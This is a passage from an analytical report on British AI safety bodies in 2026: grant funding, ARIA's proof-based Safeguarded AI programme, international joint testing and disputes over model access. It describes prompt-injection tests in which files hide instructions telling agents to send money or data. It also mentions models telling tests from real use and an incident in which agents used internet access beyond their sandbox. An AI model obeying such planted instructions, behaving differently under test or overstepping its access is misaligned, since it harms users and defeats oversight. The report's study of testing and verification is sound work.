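OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection and only allowed AISI to fund more projects that experts had already vetted. This is believable because OpenAI joined after applicants had submitted their proposals. Its contribution would pay for about 12 projects at the average award. OpenAI also argues that companies have no particular advantage in some kinds of research, and that outsiders should explore ideas that would still matter if today's methods fail.

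Under the August 2025 guidance, each funder could "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic was already a partner then, so it could have used its own criteria, though it may not have done so.

When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funder, and told them to check before releasing results. It expected ordinary grant rules to apply in most cases, with extra conditions mainly where venture capital was involved. Researchers own whatever they invent, but the fund gets a free licence to use it. An academic who found an embarrassing fault in a funder's model would still be safer with an unconditional right to publish, which AISI could have promised.

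The research agenda shows little sign of company influence. AISI invites proofs that certain methods of overseeing AI cannot work, which would be unwelcome to any developer relying on those methods.

Some of the fund's seven advisers have potential conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Bengio founded LawZero, which received a grant. The advisers guide the fund's direction, while separate panels assess the applications, and AISI's rules require assessors to consider conflicts of interest. The field is so small that excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the fund of much of the available expertise. It would still help if AISI published how it handled LawZero's application.

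AISI is also in an awkward position because it tests the models of companies whose money it wants for its grants. The companies' contributions pay for outside research, not AISI's testers, but if AISI hopes for another £5.6 million from OpenAI, it has one more reason to stay on good terms with the company. Researchers who depend on AISI for money may also hesitate to criticise its tests.

Under the selection rules, a research sponsor who has helped an applicant cannot sit on the final panel or tell the applicant the result. AISI says this is meant to prevent "advocacy bias". The rules protect applicants from favouritism, but they do not address AISI's relationship with the companies.

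Combining the two jobs has a practical benefit, since AISI's testers know which unsolved problems get in their way. The ELLIS project is a good example. The government could keep most of that benefit if AISI wrote the research agenda and UKRI, which already contributes to the fund, collected the companies' money and chose the grant recipients.

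## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds research that is likely to fail but would be very valuable if it worked. Parliament created it through a 2022 act and modelled it on DARPA, the American defence research agency. Each of ARIA's programme directors gets a budget, chooses outside teams and can change the programme's direction partway through. Unlike AISI, ARIA does not test AI models, so it does not need companies to share them.

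Safeguarded AI is a £59 million ARIA programme that aims to provide AI systems with mathematical proof that they are unlikely to cause harm. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, designed the programme.

A clean test result gives little assurance about untested situations, a limit that also applies to AISI's sabotage tests. Dalrymple's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), set out to overcome this limit with proofs, which could cover every situation within a defined range. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) added that above some level of risk, developers should have to supply such guarantees, as the builders of critical infrastructure do.

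Dalrymple also wanted rival powers to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with proven limits. He thought they might, provided that this made the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

### How the gatekeeper works

Dalrymple called his mechanism a gatekeeper. Experts, with help from AI, first write a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the system will operate. They also write a specification, which states exactly which outcomes are unacceptable and how unlikely they must be. People review every change to either document. A second AI then produces a plan, or a controller that will make decisions by itself, together with a proof that it meets the specification. A separate program checks the proof, and the operators use the system only if it passes. The condition is:

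for every C in I: P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

Here C is a starting condition, I is the set of all starting conditions the model allows, and p is the highest acceptable probability. An ordinary test estimates the same probability for a sample of conditions, but the proof has to cover every condition in I, even if there are infinitely many.

People don't have to trust the AI that finds the proof, even if it is far more capable than any person and impossible to understand, because a wrong proof will fail the check. The checker can be simple enough for people to verify. Dalrymple wanted to limit the AI that helps write the model and specification to roughly human ability, since people have to audit its work.

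### A worked example

Electricity grids were one of Dalrymple's main examples. Operators do not know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep spare power stations running and waste renewable energy. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at more than £3 billion a year. An AI controller might balance it more cheaply, but no operator would risk a national blackout by relying on one just because it had done well in tests.

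Suppose a small grid gets its power from a wind farm and one 50-megawatt power station. In the model, the wind farm may produce up to 30 megawatts less than forecast, and the power station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day. The specification limits the chance of a blackout to 1 in 10,000 a day, or about one every 27 years.

The AI first proposes a 30-megawatt battery, which the model treats as perfectly reliable. The battery can make up for any shortfall in wind but not for the loss of the power station as well. The risk could therefore reach 1 in 1,000, and no valid proof exists. The AI then adds a 50-megawatt standby generator that fails to start one time in 20. If the two machines fail independently, the chance of losing both is

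1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

This is within the limit for every shortfall in wind from 0 to 30 megawatts, so the plan passes.

A real grid has too many parts for anyone to list the combinations like this, and the controller may be a neural network. One solution is to assign a risk score to every state the grid can be in. The score can never be negative, must be at least 1 in any blackout, and must not rise on average from one moment to the next while the AI is in control. The chance of a blackout is then no higher than the score at the start of the day. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with a penny at a fair table has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching £1. In the example, a starting score of 0.00005 would prove the 1 in 20,000 figure.

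Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale certificate, and ARIA funds a project on these certificates at the University of Birmingham. Finding a suitable score may be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so finding one is a good task for an AI that nobody fully trusts.

After the system went live, the operators would keep checking that real conditions still matched the model. They could also keep a simple backup controller ready. Before each action, the software would check that the backup could still return the grid to safety afterwards. If it could not confirm this in time, the backup would take over.

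### What ARIA paid for

Dalrymple divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that describes how parts combine into wholes. The researchers were to define a common language for models, specifications and proofs, because each existing language suits one kind of system, while an electricity grid involves software, physics, weather and chance.

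The table shows how the money and teams were divided. The sums for theory and software come from the funding calls in Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

| Part of the programme | Money announced | Teams | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5m for the first year | 22 | At least 7 projects had closed by September 2026 |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2m | 3 to 6 expected | Scope enlarged after November 2025 |
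| Society, law and governance | No separate figure | 6 | Kept in the new plan |
| Machine learning | £18m | Up to 5 in a first phase | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications in industry | No separate figure | 9 in a first phase | Second phase cancelled in 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | £22m | 8 | Added in 2026 |

The nine application teams mostly did groundwork. Two of the teams were from the University of Oxford, according to its announcement *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of those chains. Researchers at AstraZeneca worked on simulating how medicines are made, and Lindus Health worked on designing clinical trials. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project on a harder version of the grid example, in which AI coordinates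 millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries.

These were sensible choices for a first phase, but they are a long way from the original goal of a safeguarded system that beats existing methods in a market worth billions of pounds. The theory is also unfinished. The researchers were supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the common language, but in May 2026 ARIA still described that as an aim.

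### Why the plan changed

In June 2025 Dalrymple was preparing to fund a secure facility where a new institute would turn frontier models into narrow, provably safe systems. He called this "the central output of all of our research". Five months later he cancelled it, shortly before applications closed.

He explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each frontier model of the previous year had been better than he expected, and he now thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to fund. When he told colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

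Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of industrial applications and made cybersecurity its priority. According to ARIA, events had disproved the assumption that dangerous models might not become openly available. Dalrymple's gatekeeper restrains only those who choose to use it. If criminals can download a capable model and remove its safeguards, potential victims need software that is much harder to hack.

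Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In her new plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she gives up hope of early international agreement on gatekeepers and instead aims to make society more resilient by using AI to write and check proofs about important software, hardware and infrastructure.

Cancelling the facility looks like a good decision, given how quickly AI learned to write proofs. Dropping the industrial phase was a bigger loss, because that phase was ARIA's best chance of showing that it is possible to prove something useful about an AI system acting in the physical world. Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but little more than a year remains.

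### AI now writes the proofs

Engineers have long been able to prove that software meets a specification, but this practice, known as formal verification, was too expensive for most software. Ammann's article for SoTA Letters, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. But a DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, produced verified flight software, including for a helicopter, that expert attackers could not break.

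AI has greatly reduced the work needed to prove properties of software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used software libraries, as Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*. The proofs apply to the compiled code that computers run.

In November Google DeepMind did the same for central parts of Signal's encryption, which also protects WhatsApp messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour close to Dalrymple's. People guided an AI in writing the specifications, other AI agents searched for proofs, and a small trusted program checked the results. One proven property is that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, though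 the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as over three million.

The work took four weeks, according to a report quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. It found no new weaknesses. When the researchers tested older versions of Signal with known faults, the system identified the faults and showed that the proof could not be completed. This check matters because, with a badly chosen specification, the proof might have succeeded on the faulty versions too.

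The Signal result supports Dalrymple's central technical bet, that people can use proofs from an AI they do not trust. It also makes ARIA's contribution less obvious, since large companies are producing such proofs without ARIA. The agency can still contribute by choosing targets that companies neglect and getting the verified software into use. Its eight cybersecurity projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. In the call for these projects, ARIA asked teams to work in eight-week cycles and to let an independent red team attack each result.

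It is too early to judge those projects. ARIA has since opened a rolling competition for more teams, offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. The first applicants were due to hear back by 30 November.

### When the model is wrong

A proof applies to the mathematical model, so it can be mathematically correct even if the model doesn't match the real world. Suppose the power station and standby generator in the example burn gas from the same pipeline. If the usual cause of failure is a loss of gas, both machines stop together. The true risk of a blackout could then be close to 1 in 1,000 a day, or about one blackout every three years, which is ten times the limit.

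Dalrymple's first answer is to put uncertainty into the model. His modelling language would let experts give a range for an unknown quantity instead of guessing its value. If they did not assume that the two machines fail independently, the best provable limit would be 1 in 1,000, and the checker would reject the plan. The operator would then have to pay for another source of reserve power. This protects against both machines failing because they share a pipeline, even if nobody has thought of that, but not against an event missing from the model altogether, such as a cyber attack that disables the battery.

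Monitoring covers part of this gap, because a fall in gas pressure might give the operators time to act, though a sudden attack might not. Dalrymple therefore wanted to begin with systems that scientists already understand and can measure well, and whose behaviour is not too sensitive to starting conditions. This approach works well for a factory or a small grid but poorly for an AI that advises a government on foreign policy, because nobody has an adequate model of world politics.

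Specifying what people want is a separate problem. One of Dalrymple's sample specifications would allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing:

P(harm with the AI, and no harm if the AI does nothing) < 1/10,000

This seems reasonable for a delivery robot, but if an AI runs a power grid, doing nothing might cause a blackout. A controller that let the blackout happen would still satisfy the formula. The designers could compare the controller with the existing control system instead, but they would have to notice the flaw first.

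Even with a correct formula, people must still decide whose electricity to cut in an emergency and how much more customers should pay for a smaller risk. Ammann treats these as political questions and wants the people affected to deliberate over them. ARIA's economists, lawyers and philosophers are studying how to organise that deliberation and how to combine conflicting preferences. Their work could make a specification more legitimate, but it cannot guarantee agreement.

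Ammann accepts the main objection, writing that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against". To improve auditing, she wants tools that show people the hidden assumptions in a specification and give them examples of behaviour it would wrongly allow. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, nearly three times the length of seL4's code. An AI that helped to write such specifications could leave a gap, by mistake or on purpose. Ammann acknowledges that the benefits of the approach still depend on how aligned and reliable the models are.

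The objection is weakest in cybersecurity, where a processor's behaviour is much easier to describe than that of the weather or a crowd, but someone still has to choose the right rule. In the July 2026 incident, AISI's agents used internet access they already had, so a proof that their sandbox worked as specified would not have stopped them.

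## The international network of institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Few governments can test a frontier model as thoroughly as AISI can. Ministers who want to know how dangerous AI is must also make sense of a large body of research on which experts often disagree. The early summits led to a joint effort on each problem. A network of national institutes develops common ways to test AI models, and a large group of scientists writes the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm. Britain helped to start both and still does much of the work to run them.

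### How the network began and changed

In Seoul in May 2024, governments declared they would support national AI safety institutes and build links between them. MLex's *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting* reports that ten jurisdictions attended the institutes' first meeting, in San Francisco that November. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the network, although governments had already agreed on the idea in Seoul.

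Britain has since taken over much of the leadership. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the American institute, chaired the network until she resigned after Donald Trump's inauguration, and nobody replaced her for months. In July 2025 the members met in Vancouver and elected AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, as chair, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. Ilott left AISI that autumn, but Britain is the network's coordinator for 2026.

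In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. AISI had dropped the same word from its own name ten months earlier. The new name describes the narrower job of agreeing on how to measure AI models, which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. NIST wrote that CAISI takes part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

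The members met in San Diego that month and published eight points of agreement in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. The members agreed, for example, that testers should decide what a test is for before running it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They had not agreed on how much to publish when the details of a test could help someone do harm, or on how to test a whole AI product instead of the model inside it.

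The network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and released their first guide to best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes answers that three members proposed to the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about subjects such as biological weapons data and ways to defeat safeguards. France's advised testers with little money to ask first which decision a test would inform, and what result would change it.

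### The third joint test

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a small pilot. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which compared results across languages. The third, published in July 2025, dealt with agents and was the largest. Every member except the United States took part, though the hacking tests used software that the American institute had written. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

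Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The researchers gave two models, one closed and one open-weight, the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The rest required the agent to detect a danger on its own, such as a password in a batch of tweets it was supposed to post. All the tools were simulated. Human annotators read the record of each attempt and marked it pass or fail.

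The closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the open one 23%. These figures reflect more than safety, because an agent also failed harmless tasks if it refused to help, and failed some of them if it could not work the tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English went wrong in execution. The French team concluded that an overall pass rate was "extremely difficult to interpret".

A model could also get a better safety score because it was less capable. The Canadian team, which tested the models in Farsi, found that they followed hidden instructions less often in Farsi than in English. The team suspected that the models were worse at following Farsi instructions in general, and expected them to become less safe in the language as they became more capable.

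Britain led the work on hacking. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models on two public sets of capture-the-flag challenges, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 mostly easier tasks). They agreed on a standard set-up of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time to measure its effect. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the records.

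### Why laboratories get different scores

The pilot had already shown that laboratories can easily get different results when testing the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, several points below the others. After comparing code, the three teams traced the gap to how their software extracted the answers and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

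On a reading test, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The British team used basic ones, and the model scored 73.3. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. Both scores are correct, but the British one is closer to what a casual user would see, and the American one is closer to what the model can do.

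In the third exercise, the choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, the better hacking model, Model E, solved about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks but only about a tenth of those in Cybench. A laboratory that used only one of these benchmarks could judge the model a competent hacker or a poor one, depending on which it chose.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39% but hardly affected Model F. The summary of findings in the report by Seah and colleagues gives the two models the wrong way round, but the detailed results are clear.

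Faulty tests also lowered scores. The instructions for one task referred to encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, and this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of missing files, broken connections or similar faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. A more capable model might have worked around many of these faults, but a laboratory that doesn't check for them may conclude that a model is less dangerous than it is.

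Some of the variation was due to chance. On roughly half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The fraud and leakage tests ran each task only once. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so a difference of a few points between two languages means very little.

Marking the results was another problem. The researchers tried using two other models as judges, which would be much cheaper than paying people. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. In one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without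 removing the name.

Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely improved the models' results, because Model E used the extra tokens to repeat itself and Model F tended to give up early. This finding soon became outdated when AISI's 2026 tests showed that newer models keep improving well beyond that limit, as Seah and colleagues had warned might happen. They advised testers to find the point where extra tokens stop helping and set the limit beyond it. That still works, but testers have to find that point again for each generation of models.

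### National bodies compared

The members of the network do quite different jobs at home. The table compares six of them.

| Body | Legal power over developers | Access to models | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | None | Voluntary, sometimes before release | Testing frontier models for severe risks; safety research |
| United States: CAISI | None | Voluntary, sometimes before release | Measurement and voluntary standards; promoting American interests |
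| European Union: AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Can demand it by law | Regulation, with testing in support |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary | Testing methods and guidance |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary | Testing methods, for AI products as well as models |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary | Safety research and testing methods |

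The institutes also differ greatly in size. AISI has about 200 staff and £66 million a year, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly nine times CAISI's expected budget for 2026. Canada set up its institute in 2024 with C$50 million for five years, or roughly £5 million a year.

The AI Office is the only one of the six that can compel companies to act. That power helps when a company refuses to cooperate, but it may make companies more guarded when cooperation is voluntary. Pralle and colleagues see this problem in Germany's new institute, which has begun as a joint operation of the federal cybersecurity agency and the Federal Network Agency. Because the Federal Network Agency also enforces the EU's AI Act in Germany, a developer might fear that anything it showed the institute in confidence would reach the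 regulator. The researchers suggest that the institute pass on only general findings that do not identify a developer.

By this reasoning, AISI's lack of power has helped it get access, since a company that shares a model risks an embarrassing result but not a fine. The disadvantage became clear in September 2026, when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing and AISI could do nothing about it.

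### Agreements with Australia and Germany

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 attracted interest from other governments. That month the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain had partnered with Canada's institute since 2024, and it made two new agreements by the end of June.

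Kanishka Narayan signed a memorandum with Australia in Canberra on 25 May. The two institutes are to share information about what frontier models can do, carry out joint research and possibly exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia had been a member of the network since 2024 but was still setting up its own institute when it signed, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

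The joint statement with Germany followed on 30 June, about three weeks after Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute. The text, reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, commits both sides to share best practice, align their research priorities and exchange expertise, while respecting the powers of the EU's AI Office.

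Germany has the most to gain. Its institute, which the government has placed in Berlin for now, will have no regulatory role, and its permanent legal form is undecided. Proposals for its budget, modelled on Britain's, start at €60 million a year. Civil service pay rules could make hiring hard, so Pralle and colleagues suggest setting up the institute as a state-owned company that can pay more. Until Germany has its own experts, they write, it will depend on what institutes abroad are willing to share.

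Published accounts of both agreements describe commitments to share information and expertise, but they don't mention access to unreleased models. AISI said at the time that Britain's April 2024 agreement with the United States included access to models. AISI can hardly offer the same to Australia or Germany, because the models belong to companies that provide access on their own terms. Its partners can learn from AISI how to test a frontier model, but they still have to persuade a developer to let them use one.

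### China outside the network

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but has never belonged to the network. Inviting China would be hard while CAISI describes its participation partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that relations were getting worse.

The institutes test Chinese models. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. They found it worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. AISI has also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. But testers can only examine such models after release, which is too late for the developer to fix faults before criminals can get a copy.

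China does take part in wider discussions. It has a representative on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report, and all 193 UN members were invited to a new dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that summer. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82* that China and the United States also began their own dialogue on AI in September, when Xi Jinping visited the White House. The two governments whose companies build most frontier models may therefore settle the important questions without the network.

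### Does the network decide anything?

The network does a lot of measurement but makes few decisions. It has not set a level of risk at which a company should withhold a model. The researchers in the third exercise deliberately focused more on methods than on results. They kept the models' names secret, so no government could have acted on the scores.

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is narrower still. It covers automated tests in which software marks a model's answers. It leaves out how to interpret the results, attacks on safeguards and tests of how models tend to behave. It also leaves out most of what is peculiar to agents, including how to set up a sandbox, for which it refers readers to other publications. AISI announced the guide on 23 July, two days before the July incident in its own tests began.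 A better guide might not have prevented the incident, but the network's agreed advice was clearly well behind its members' most dangerous work. The members have said they will cover agents next.

The guide also warns that testers who automate their marking may drift towards testing whatever a computer can easily score instead of what they wanted to know. A network that concentrates on measurement runs the same risk.

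The best defence of the network is that governments cannot share a rule until they agree on how to measure what it covers. If they had banned any model that scored above 93% on the pilot's mathematics problems, Llama would have been illegal on the American and British results and legal on Singapore's, until someone found the fault in the software. The EU's code of practice already requires developers' tests to be valid and reproducible, so EU regulators can use better methods directly.

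This defence would be stronger if someone were working on the rule. Governments have still not produced the shared risk thresholds they promised in Seoul. The network is unlikely to set them, because its members include both the EU, which regulates frontier AI, and an American administration that prefers voluntary standards. Keeping to measurement probably holds them together. A network limited to measurement is worth having, as long as governments don't treat it as a substitute for deciding how much risk to accept.

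### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. Britain commissions the report, and its secretariat works inside AISI, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published on 3 February 2026.

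Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. The panel gives technical feedback, but the writers have full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). By contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report from the United Nations' climate panel line by line. No government can remove a finding from the AI report, but none has endorsed the findings either.

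This freedom also lets the writers describe disputes among experts without resolving them, because they do not have to negotiate a position that every country accepts. The interim version set out areas of disagreement alongside its findings.

A sceptic might still worry that the report's leadership is biased. Its chair, Bengio, is among the best-known scientists warning about loss of control, and his non-profit, LawZero, has a grant from the institute that houses the secretariat. The large writing team and the panel's comments, including those from China's nominee, should limit any bias but cannot remove it entirely, because the chair and the secretariat strongly influence what a long report emphasises.

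### What the 2026 edition concluded

The International AI Safety Report found that AI had continued to grow more capable. It also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. AISI later encountered this problem when it tested Mythos 5 for sabotage.

The International AI Safety Report mainly advises managing risk by combining several methods, because each can fail. A developer might work out in advance how someone could misuse a model, test whether the model could help them, and collect reports of incidents after release. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the incident reports may still reveal it. The International AI Safety Report does not recommend specific laws. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes it as an evidence base for decision-makers.

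A yearly report on AI also goes out of date quickly. This edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and almost six months before the incident in AISI's tests, so a minister who relied on it alone in December would have missed much of the year's most important evidence.

### Whether governments use it

There is little evidence that the report has changed a government's mind. Its publishers said the findings would inform the New Delhi summit later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), but the summit's declaration left out loss of control. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) recommends the report as a source for informed policymaking and names the Australians who contributed, but does not connect it to any particular decision.

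Officials may well use the International AI Safety Report in ways that are hard to verify because they leave no public trace, such as briefing a new minister or checking a company's claims. This would be valuable in countries without their own institute.

The report now has a rival with a broader mandate, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first report informed the Geneva dialogue. Bengio, who chairs the British-backed report, also co-chairs the UN panel. On 23 September 2026 he told a Security Council meeting that no country could contain the risks of frontier AI alone. He asked governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to set up a shared system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The British-backed report, by contrast, makes no policy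 recommendations.

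## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

AISI's continued access to American models before their release was uncertain for about six weeks in September and October 2026. Anthropic launched a model without letting AISI test it first. Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to make Britain wait until American agencies had done their own tests. By 11 October the White House had reportedly reversed its position, but the episode started a debate about what Britain should do if it happens again.

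### What the companies share, and why

AISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements that no law enforces. For example, the British government and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2025. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, describes the memorandum as non-binding. One of the memorandum's five parts covers joint work with AISI on models' capabilities and security risks.

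AISI can get much more access than an ordinary customer. In September 2025, according to eWeek, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions it did not offer to the public, and internal security information. The researchers also saw early safeguards and data from the classifiers that detect harmful requests, while they looked for ways past these protections.

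In return, Anthropic gets free testing from specialists it would struggle to hire, including people with links to the intelligence services, and it has used the findings to change its defences. It probably also gets some goodwill from a possible customer, since the same memorandum covers possible uses of its model Claude in online public services.

### Cooperation with Washington, and the first restrictions

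At first the American government made access easier. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing, and later that year their institutes examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes, AISI and CAISI, were still working together in July 2026, when they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. But that model was Chinese and already public, so neither government had to worry about sharing an American company's secrets.

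By then Washington was taking more control over who could use the best American models. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without being able to block their release. In June, President Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary testing and avoided a licensing system.

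On 12 June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying, and said it believed the order was a misunderstanding. Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying for a British exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, but Mythos 5 remained available only to selected American organisations.

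AISI seems to have escaped these restrictions. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with both models before release. It was still running Mythos 5 in late July, when its tests went wrong. Britain therefore had some reason to think its testers would get a model even when British customers could not.

### The model AISI did not get

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only for approved American organisations. It uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released generally, but allows sensitive hacking and biology work that Fable blocks. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American bodies had. The newspaper's sources said British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to suit the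 Trump administration.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. That can be true only of the period since early access became routine, and early access was reportedly not yet routine in early 2024.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release "only last week" (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons on 9 September, Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safe. He said he had given the AI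 minister a seat at the Cabinet table, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. Pressure from the American government fits the facts better than two other explanations, and evidence of it emerged two weeks later. The July incident is one possible reason, because Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after it and AISI had suspended its own riskiest ones. But AISI could still run other kinds of test, as it did on GPT-6 Astra. A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic was punishing AISI for publishing an embarrassing report in August, but that report also covered a misbehaving OpenAI model, and OpenAI still shared Astra.

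### The White House request

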